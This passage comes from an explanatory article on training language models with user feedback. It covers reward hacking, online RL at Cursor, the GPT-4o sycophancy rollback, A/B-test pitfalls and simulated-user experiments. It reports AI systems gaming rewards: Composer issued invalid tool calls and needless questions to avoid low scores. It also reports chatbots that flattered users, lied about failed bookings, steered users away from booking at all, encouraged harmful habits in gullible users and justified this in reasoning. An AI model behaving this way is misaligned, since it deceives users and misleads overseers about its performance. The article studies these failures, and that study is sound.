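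Length penalties have a narrower purpose, and the evidence for them is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that, in experiments on DPO-like methods, correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. One possible reason is that a policy that can no longer gain from length exploits some other flaw in the reward. AdLlama's developers used a length penalty and still had to deal with irrelevant and repetitive ads.

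Han and colleagues dealt with length earlier by checking that P[Love] scores correlated only weakly with it (0.10). This seems to have worked for length, since the aggressive model's responses ended up 2% shorter than the baseline's, but it did not address the goodbyes.

Early stopping takes little effort, but developers have to know when to stop. They can't judge this from the learned reward, because quality may start to fall while that reward is still rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends using a measure of quality that plays no part in the optimization. AdLlama's developers used a second reward model and human comparisons for this purpose. A company could use Aouad and colleagues' rule to roughly estimate how the stopping point should change as it collects more data, but it would first need a good stopping point to scale from.

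### Several reward models

Training can also use an *ensemble* of reward models. Each model scores every output, and the policy trains on the average score or on a more cautious combination, such as the lowest score. An output that exploits one model's error then gains little unless the others make the same error.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect gains in the learned reward from training under a KL penalty to carry over to the true reward, as long as the two rewards are close on the starting model's outputs. Averaging several reward models can bring the learned reward closer to the true one.

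The benefit of averaging reward models depends on how different their errors are. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the variance of the error by 37.5%, and averaging any number can't reduce it by more than half.

Experiments support this. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier studies found that cautious combinations greatly reduced overoptimization, especially with noisy labels, so they may suit click data, which is noisy. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because their members shared some errors. In Meta's case, goodbyes did earn Love reactions, so every model trained on those reactions would probably have learned that pattern.

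### Training on tested explanations

In *From What Works to Why It Works*, Tong Wang, K. Sudhir and Hengguang Zhou try to change what the model learns from each comparison in Upworthy's headline tests. Standard fine-tuning raised the share of headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. A modest advantage in the tests could explain this increase, since the word would need to win only about 62% of its comparisons if β in DPO's objective were 0.1 and the headlines were otherwise alike. Sudhir reported in a 2026 talk that the fine-tuned model also overused its five most common words and almost stopped using words outside the 500 most common.

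To address this, they first give a language model small batches of headline pairs and prompt it to explain why the winners won. For example, a winner might leave a question open or focus on one person. The researchers test each explanation by whether it improves the headlines that a model generates across the whole training set, then search for the best combination. They include the chosen explanations in the input during fine-tuning. The KL penalty still limits how far the model moves, while the explanations steer it toward particular ways of writing.

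Human judges preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for those from standard fine-tuning. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* reports a larger lead. In the evaluation it describes, about 150 people chose the new model's headlines 44% of the time and those from standard fine-tuning or human writers about 30% each. The method also reduced clickbait and exaggeration and kept more of the vocabulary, though the researchers targeted none of these directly. It helped most when there was little data.

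Wang, Sudhir and Zhou also tried penalizing clickbait directly, but neither that nor any other alternative they tested improved every measure at once. This supports using explanations rather than a penalty during training. A developer can also control clickbait while the model is writing. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as the overuse of otherwise legitimate techniques for attracting readers. Its system uses one model to steer the text toward those techniques and another to steer it away when it starts to look like clickbait.

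People preferred the explanation-trained headlines in the human evaluations, which matters to a publisher that wants to keep its readers' trust. But these evaluations are weak evidence about clicks, because respondents in Ye and colleagues' headline survey could hardly predict them.

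## Training and testing on live users

Meta trained AdLlama in a single round, on clicks it had already recorded. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, instead repeatedly releases a version of its model, collects a few hours of users' reactions and updates the model. The feedback therefore always concerns the kind of output the model currently produces. But the reactions are noisy, some arrive late, and the model itself has influenced the user behavior that Cursor learns from.

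### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. A version trained on live users' reactions came out in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that unwanted suggestions interrupt the programmer, and that the code so far is sometimes not enough to predict the next edit. The model therefore has to learn when not to make a suggestion.

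GitHub's rival product, Copilot, had a separate filter for this in 2022. It scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor put the cost of a bad suggestion into the reward instead. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

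expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model earns the most reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion. A reward that ignored size would favor trivial edits, such as adding a closing bracket, that users almost always accept.

No reward model is needed here, because the user's keypress supplies the reward. Training uses a *policy gradient*, which makes outputs more likely in proportion to the reward they earned:

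gradient of average reward = average of [reward × gradient of log π(y | x)]

The average has to be taken over outputs from the current policy, called *on-policy* data, so data collected before an update can't be used directly after it. Developers can reweight the old data, but the weights become unstable for long outputs. Cursor instead releases each updated model and collects new data, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

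A single keypress provides very little information. A suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance is worth showing, but its expected reward is only 0.05, while individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.46. It takes about 340 such suggestions for the average reward to be two standard errors above zero. Cursor can collect enough data for frequent updates because Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million in a typical cycle. A product with a few thousand users could not update nearly as often.

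The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so if the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected. That is a benefit, but it isn't evidence that the accepted suggestions got better.

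### A coding agent updated every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulation can reproduce the computer quite well but not the person giving the instructions.

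Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights and runs the new version through benchmarks to catch serious regressions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Even so, the reward is noisy enough that training needs large batches.

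An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't report the number of users, the length of the test or any margins of error. The drop in waiting time also complicates the result, since people who wait less may complain less about the same code. Because Cursor builds its reward from users' responses, the two quality measures are probably close to what it trained on. They are decent evidence that the loop changes what users do, but an edit can also stay in the code because nobody has checked it.

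Users' follow-up messages are difficult to use as a training signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to improve models with the feedback in these messages, including what users complained about. This helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

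In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward came from its edits, and it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse choice. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the rate of editing was dropping, and changed the reward. Otherwise, the rate would have fallen steeply.

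Cursor doesn't describe the change, but one option would be to give questions a small negative reward. If the reward is 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user undoes, and 0 for a question, the model gets the highest expected reward by asking whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept. A reward of −0.2 for each question would lower that threshold to 40%.

In both cases, Composer found an option that guaranteed a score of 0 on tasks where a real attempt would probably score below 0. Tab has such an option by design, because showing nothing does the programmer little harm. But a broken call or a needless question wastes the user's time.

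Meta had the opposite problem with questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up clicks favored long answers over questions. Training can produce too many questions or too few, depending on how the reward treats a turn that doesn't complete the task.

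Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. As they acknowledge, this argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. When it doesn't, the model may annoy users without getting a lower reward. Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring the rate of editing, and doesn't say how it found the broken calls. These cases are better evidence for monitoring several measures than for relying on users to correct the reward.

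### Data that the model has shaped

Meta's experience supports Cursor's emphasis on fresh data. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on conversations with its latest version and another on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement per active user.

Reward models also went out of date quickly. One that Meta trained on raters' comparisons up to September 2024 picked the response raters preferred in 72.5% of pairs from its latest batch, but in only 57.5% of pairs collected by late December. A successor whose training data also included the December comparisons reached 74.2% on those pairs. In another set, where the raters themselves chatted with the characters, the September model's accuracy on the December pairs was 51.3%, hardly better than guessing.

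But the model's earlier decisions affect fresh data too. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that ranks potential car buyers, or leads, so that a carmaker's sales staff know whom to call first. The system produces a ranking instead of text, but its training borrows from GRPO and from AdLlama's use of business results as a reward. The staff can promptly follow up on only the top 10,000 leads each day. About 1.5% of leads convert, meaning they commit to buying a car within 30 days.

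Zhang points out that a conversion depends partly on the buyer's interest and partly on the effort of the salesperson. A model trained on past conversions learns a mixture of the two, and may favor people who readily answer the phone over people who would buy if someone kept trying. SalesLoop's reward for each lead is:

reward = y × 1/log₂(rank + 1) × (1 − days/30)

Here y is 1 if the lead converts and 0 otherwise, rank is the position the model gave the lead, and days is the time until conversion. If the model ranked a lead first and it converts after three days, it earns 0.9. The same lead would earn 0.09 if the model had ranked it 1,000th.

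This formula doesn't correct for effort, and its rank term could make the problem worse. Suppose two types of lead are equally promising, and each converts 3% of the time with a prompt call and 1% without one. The current model happens to rank type A around 1,000th and type B around 20,000th, so only type A gets prompt calls. Type A then converts three times as often, and each of its conversions earns 1.4 times as much reward. On average, a type A lead earns about 4.3 times as much reward as a type B lead, although the two types differ only in the model's earlier ranking.

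The company could break this circle by promptly calling a small random sample of low-ranked leads and learning from the results. Zhang lists this kind of exploration as future work.

SalesLoop can also update only once a month, because the company needs 30 days to know whether a lead has converted. Zhang suggests using earlier signs of interest, such as test-drive bookings, to update weekly or daily. A model trained on these surrogate outcomes might favor people who enjoy test drives, whether or not they are likely to buy.

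### An update that users liked

OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had realized that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began fully reverting to the earlier version.

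The update combined several changes, including the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and so likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

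The common explanation is that OpenAI's model began flattering users because the company trained it on thumbs-up clicks. This is plausible, but it goes further than OpenAI's own account. That account doesn't include an experiment that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift came from the clicks.

The failure of the review is better documented. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it trusted the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions.

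The A/B test could hardly have detected sycophancy. OpenAI's live tests measure the thumbs-up rate, which users who enjoy flattery raise, so a high rate could come from either a better model or a more flattering one. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, and it has added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

A live test did catch a failure at Meta. By one learned measure, the twelfth version of the company's character model beat the previous version 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized the reward, and now aim to keep such win rates below 65%. They also use predicted reactions only to help choose which responses the model should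 imitate, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

Meta's test measured engagement, which was what the company wanted to increase, so it showed that a reward model predicted engagement badly. OpenAI wanted good answers, but its test measured which answers users liked and so could not show where the two differed.

### Which failures users can expose

Cursor and OpenAI seem to have learned opposite lessons about real users. The disagreement mostly disappears if one asks whether the user can see the harm, how soon, and whether the reward records it:

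| Failure | Can the user see it? | How soon? | Likely effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't run | Yes | Minutes | Lower, when the user undoes the edit |
| A needless question | Yes | At once | None, unless the reward counts questions |
| A security hole in code that works | Rarely | Months, if ever | Higher, because the edit stays |
| Praise for a bad business plan | Seldom | Months | Higher, if the user clicks thumbs-up |

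Cursor's argument works well for the first row because Composer's users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, well before the next version is due. It works badly for the last two rows, where frequent updates make the problem worse. If a harm takes 30 days to appear, a model updated every five hours will have changed 144 times before there is any evidence of the harm.

Some harms also keep people using the product. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. This is a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation may have drawn such messages out of the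 chatbot. But a reward for longer conversations would favor these messages whether or not they caused the extra length.

The GPT-4o episode gives Cursor's view some support, because the problem became clear within two days of the full release. One reason may be that flattery is easier to recognize in other people's conversations. A user whose plan is called brilliant can't tell whether the praise is deserved, but users can recognize the flattery when a thousand of them compare their conversations. A company can learn about this from complaints and public discussion, but not from an average thumbs-up rate.

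Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. Users will then give feedback less often, but on finished work, which is easier to judge than a single edit, although they may still miss a security hole.

### Reading an A/B test

#### The unit of randomization

A result can look far more certain than it is if the analysis ignores how the company assigned people to groups. SalesLoop's 160-day test randomly assigned 280 salespeople in two Chinese provinces either to SalesLoop or to the model it started from, which stayed fixed:

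| | Province A | Province B |
|---|---|---|
| Salespeople per group | 60 | 80 |
| Conversions with SalesLoop | 2,142 | 2,653 |
| Conversions with the fixed model | 2,046 | 2,441 |
| Difference | +4.7% | +8.7% |
| Reported p-value | 0.047 | 0.002 |

The p-values come from comparing the two groups' totals week by week. That treats every week as a new experiment, although each group kept the same salespeople throughout. If one group happened to get better salespeople, it would do better week after week, and this would look like evidence for the software.

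Even if all salespeople were equally good, random variation in the number of conversions would give Province A a p-value of about 0.14. Province B's would be about 0.003, which is still strong evidence. But if salespeople's underlying sales rates typically differed from the average by 20%, Province B's p-value would be about 0.05, and with a 30% difference, about 0.13. Comparing individual salespeople, adjusted for their earlier sales, would settle this.

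The timing of the test also raises doubt, because both groups may have used identical models for most of January. They started with the same model on December 26, and SalesLoop's first update may have had to wait 30 days for conversions from the test. Yet the SalesLoop group in Province B had 12.5% more conversions in January. If the models were identical, a gap that large suggests chance or better salespeople. The later months look better, with 11.1% more conversions in April and 15.0% more in May, so SalesLoop may well have helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

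#### Enough data for the question

Suppose that Cursor's users used to keep 70% of the agent's edits, and that the reported gain of 2.28% is relative, so they now keep 71.6%. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting this takes about 13,000 edits per version. One user's edits tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the number by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of edits per user and ρ is the correlation between edits by the same user. With 50 edits per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, and the test needs nearly 80,000 edits per version. A company with Cursor's traffic can easily collect that many.

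Developers can't test every update separately on live users. If a measured gain had built up evenly over 50 updates, detecting the effect of any one of them would take 2,500 times as much data as detecting the total. Live tests can therefore only judge many updates together, so benchmarks have to catch individual bad ones.

A small A/B test can easily show that users like a model, but it provides almost no evidence about rare harms. To detect a rise in dangerous advice from 1 conversation in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a company needs at least 160,000 conversations per version, and somebody has to recognize the advice as dangerous.

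#### Spillover between groups

An A/B test also assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. Salespeople who share a pool of leads would break this assumption, because a better ranking for one group would leave worse leads for the other. The measured gap between the groups would then overstate the gain from giving everyone the better ranking. In AdLlama's test, advertisers may likewise have competed for the same readers' attention.

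Programmers on the same team share code, so the model assigned to one can affect whether a colleague's edit survives. Randomizing whole teams avoids this but leaves fewer independent units. Live training also lets one version affect the other when a model learns from both groups' data.

#### Averages that hide people

Nie and colleagues report engagement per active user, which leaves out anyone who didn't use the product during the test. Suppose five casual users send 2 messages each and five keen users send 20 each, an average of 11 per active user. If a new model drives the casual users away, the average rises to 20 even though the total falls from 110 messages to 100. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns of the same pattern in clicks per active user. Meta guards against it by also reporting how regularly all users in each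 group engage.

An overall average can also hide effects on a small group. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) uses a learned measure of engagement to screen chatbots before live tests. It acknowledges that a version could help an underrepresented group but be dropped because it barely changes the average, and that no reported metric would show the loss.

A test should also measure outcomes that the company did not train on. For a coding model, these might be later bug reports and the share of requests that end in an edit. For a chatbot, they might be factual errors and how users judge the advice a month later. In Meta's test of Love reactions, the strongest training would have looked best if the count of hearts had been the only measure.

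#### Effects that take months

Google's research on search ads is a well-known example of users changing slowly. An A/B test may show that extra ads bring in more money, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google calls *ads blindness*. People who see good ads may start to click more. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured both effects.

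Running an A/B test for longer didn't work because the immediate effect of the extra ads varied with the season and with other changes to the search page, and this variation hid the smaller change in users' habits. So after a treatment period, usually about three months, the researchers showed both groups the same ads again. Any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had experienced earlier. They also compared the groups before the treatment to check that the two were alike.

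That design produces a result only at the end. To track the change as it happened, the researchers added a group whose members changed daily, so that each person got the new ads for only one day. Each day, this group and the long-term group saw the same ads, but only the long-term group had had time to adapt.

Across ten changes to Google's ads, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a curve close to:

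learned change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/T))

Here L is the eventual change and T sets the speed. In an invented case, extra ads raise revenue by 3% immediately, users eventually click 5% less, and T is 60 days:

| Day of the test | Learned change in clicks | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | +2.9% |
| 14 | −1.0% | +1.9% |
| 90 | −3.9% | −1.0% |
| Eventually | −5.0% | −2.2% |

A two-week test would favor the extra ads, but the company would start to lose money after about 52 days. In Google's data, what users learned depended on ad quality, which Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) measured in *Focus on the Long-Term* by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Google cut the ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

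The method has limits. Google randomized *cookies*, small files that identify a browser, so someone with a phone and a laptop could be in both groups, and people who delete their cookies drop out of a long study. Each three-month study also gives only one data point about what drives the long-term effect. The researchers make a good argument that problems with cookies wouldn't explain why better ads reliably led to more clicks.

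Early results can also overstate a benefit because people tend to try new things. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. Sigerson and colleagues report that one platform therefore ignores the first few days of every test. Other benefits appear only later, as when Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones. Users spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group.

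According to the same workshop, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily use. If chatbots are similar and the effect grows along a curve like Google's, only about 15% of the final effect would have appeared by the end of a seven-day test such as Meta's.

The usual remedy is a long *holdout*, a group of users that stays on the old version for months. But *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) notes that business platforms often can't keep a control group on an old AI model, because of the maintenance cost and because customers end up with different products.

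Continual training also makes a holdout harder to interpret. After three months of updates every five hours, the treatment group has used more than 400 versions of the model, and the result applies to the whole sequence. Until June 2026, SalesLoop's control group used a model trained on data from July to September 2025, so part of SalesLoop's advantage may come from newer data. A second control group, with a model trained on the same recent data each month but toward the old objective, would separate the effect of the new reward from the effect of newer data.

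## Experiments in which the metric and the goal part

Researchers have trained models on simulated users so they can raise a metric and check what else changes. An experiment on real people to isolate the effect of thumbs-up clicks on a chatbot such as GPT-4o would be expensive, and it would be unethical if the chatbot might encourage someone's drug habit.

### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up clicks

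Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training. Another copy of the model played most of the users and rated the chatbot's replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the chatbot on those with especially good or bad ratings, and the updated chatbot then talked to the users again. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer rather than a comparison between two answers.

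The conversations began from 128,000 different openings in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
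| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

The researchers built part of this result into the experiment by writing instructions that made the simulated users reward bad answers. They concede that the setting with risky advice is unrealistic. The experiment is better evidence of how easily training finds such rewards, even though the chatbot's safety training discouraged harmful replies and the chatbot could discover them only by occasionally producing one at random.

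Williams and colleagues also tested a version in which most users gave sensible feedback. They divided the users with personal problems into independent people and gullible or dependent ones, and only the gullible or dependent users rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit. Even when just 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the gullible users from background information in the prompt, even when that information did not call them gullible.

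An average over all users gives a small group little protection, because a policy can answer different prompts differently. Suppose that independent users approve of sound advice 70% of the time. Gullible users approve of it 20% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. The overall thumbs-up rates are:

sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 20% = 69.0%

encouragement for gullible users only: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 90% = 70.4%

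The harmful policy gets the higher rate. A company would need about 17,000 conversations per version to detect the difference, by the rule of thumb for A/B tests, and would record the change as an improvement.

This danger is greater with user reactions than with raters' judgments. A prompt usually contains nothing about the contractor who will judge the answer, so the model can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who write their own prompts and chat with the model are less protected.

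The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all, which is harder for filters and users to detect. For example, it questioned whether users wanted to visit New York in such weather.

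Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were gullible, they showed none, presumably because the test prompts didn't contain the cues that set off the behavior. Adding safety data improved test scores, but the chatbots still encouraged harmful habits. The researchers also had a chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. In the examples they read, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who looked for openly bad intentions would have found few.

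### Competing for customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts that would beat a rival text. Each task had 1,024 real products, candidates or news stories for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each picked one. The model then learned to imitate the version most of them picked. In a variant called text feedback, which usually did slightly better, the model also learned to predict what they thought of both versions.

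The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source material. GPT-4o then checked the results, flagging sales pitches that might be deceptive and speeches or posts with figures that weren't in the source. The table gives the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
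| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The share of speeches with populist language such as "take back" also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The share of posts that encouraged unsafe behavior rose by less than half a percentage point for each model.

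These numbers are less dramatic than those in the paper's abstract, which pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. The abstract's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from about 17 flagged posts to 49 out of 1,024, which is too large to attribute to chance. But Llama's flagged sales pitches rose only from about 23 to 27, which could easily be due to chance, and its flagged posts fell from about 80 to 57.

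The checks were also crude. They counted a post as disinformation if it added a number that wasn't in the article, so they missed false statements without numbers and flagged correct figures from other sources. They did catch some real errors, such as when a trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 and the article said at least 78.

El and Zou then repeated the study with a different simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models won at least as many choices on average. Deceptive pitches still rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%, but unsupported figures in speeches did not rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence that competition makes models exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them invent facts.

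### What a simulated audience can stand in for

*Moloch's Bargain* uses the choices of simulated people to represent sales, votes and engagement, which are population metrics. But each simulated person read two texts side by side and chose one, as a rater does. Real shoppers usually see one pitch for a product, and many buy nothing. The experiment is therefore closer to RLHF with an unusual panel of raters than to training on a conversion rate.

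Many of the personas on the panel were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. GPT-4o-mini played every persona, so the models may partly have learned GPT-4o-mini's own preferences.

To check this, El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions from Llama, one written before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The reported p-value of 0.00016 was calculated as if all 925 choices were independent, although they came from 38 people and only 49 products. If choices about the same product had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.02. So the gain probably carries over to people's stated choices, but the experiment didn't measure actual purchases.

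The check also provides little evidence about whether real audiences would reward the harms. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A simulated customer can't receive the case and return it if the claim is false. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

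Simulated users can show what training does if some people reward a bad answer, but not how many people do. The GPT-4o episode suggests that enough people reward flattery to matter, but neither study has comparable evidence for drug use or false bookings.

### Where sycophancy comes from

A common explanation of sycophancy is that raters prefer answers that agree with them and RLHF amplifies this preference. Two papers from 2026 examine that explanation.

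Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when the amplification should happen. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and start from the exact solution to RLHF's objective, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the starting model agrees with the user with probability p, then:

chance of agreeing after training = p·m₁ / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

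Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Training increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, which means that agreeing answers have to be overrepresented among the answers the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a user believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Raters choose agreement over correction 55% of the time, so every answer that agrees scores 0.2 higher than every answer that corrects the user. The trained model then agrees 23% of the time with β at 1, and 65% of the time with β at 0.1. If the starting model never agreed, the trained model wouldn't either, because training in this idealized form can only reweight answers the model already gives.

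When the KL penalty is weak, training can make a behavior more common even if it scores worse on average. Suppose instead that correcting answers all score 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.2 and the tenth, a charming one, scores 0.5, so agreement scores worse on average. With β at 1, training lowers the rate of agreement from 20% to 18%. With β at 0.1, training favors the charming answers so strongly that the rate rises to 79%. A developer could therefore measure a fall in sycophancy after light training, then a rise as training continued.

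The paper also relates the scores to the raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry model describes those choices correctly, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement. Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favors correction on average, provided they reject a few agreeing answers almost every time.

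To see how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

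The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. The paper's remedy is to subtract β·log(m₁/m₀) from the score of agreeing answers when the user is wrong and this amount is positive. In the first Great Wall example, the amount is 0.2, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. But the remedy requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement during training, and the researchers did not test it.

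Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published intermediate versions. They used three tests. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and the third how much it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The averages over the three models are:

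| Test | After text prediction | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which in these models used DPO or a similar method. Of the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised the score in four, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered the score in four and left one unchanged, so the average change over all nine was 0.3 points. OLMo's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from a later stage, reinforcement learning on answers that programs could check.

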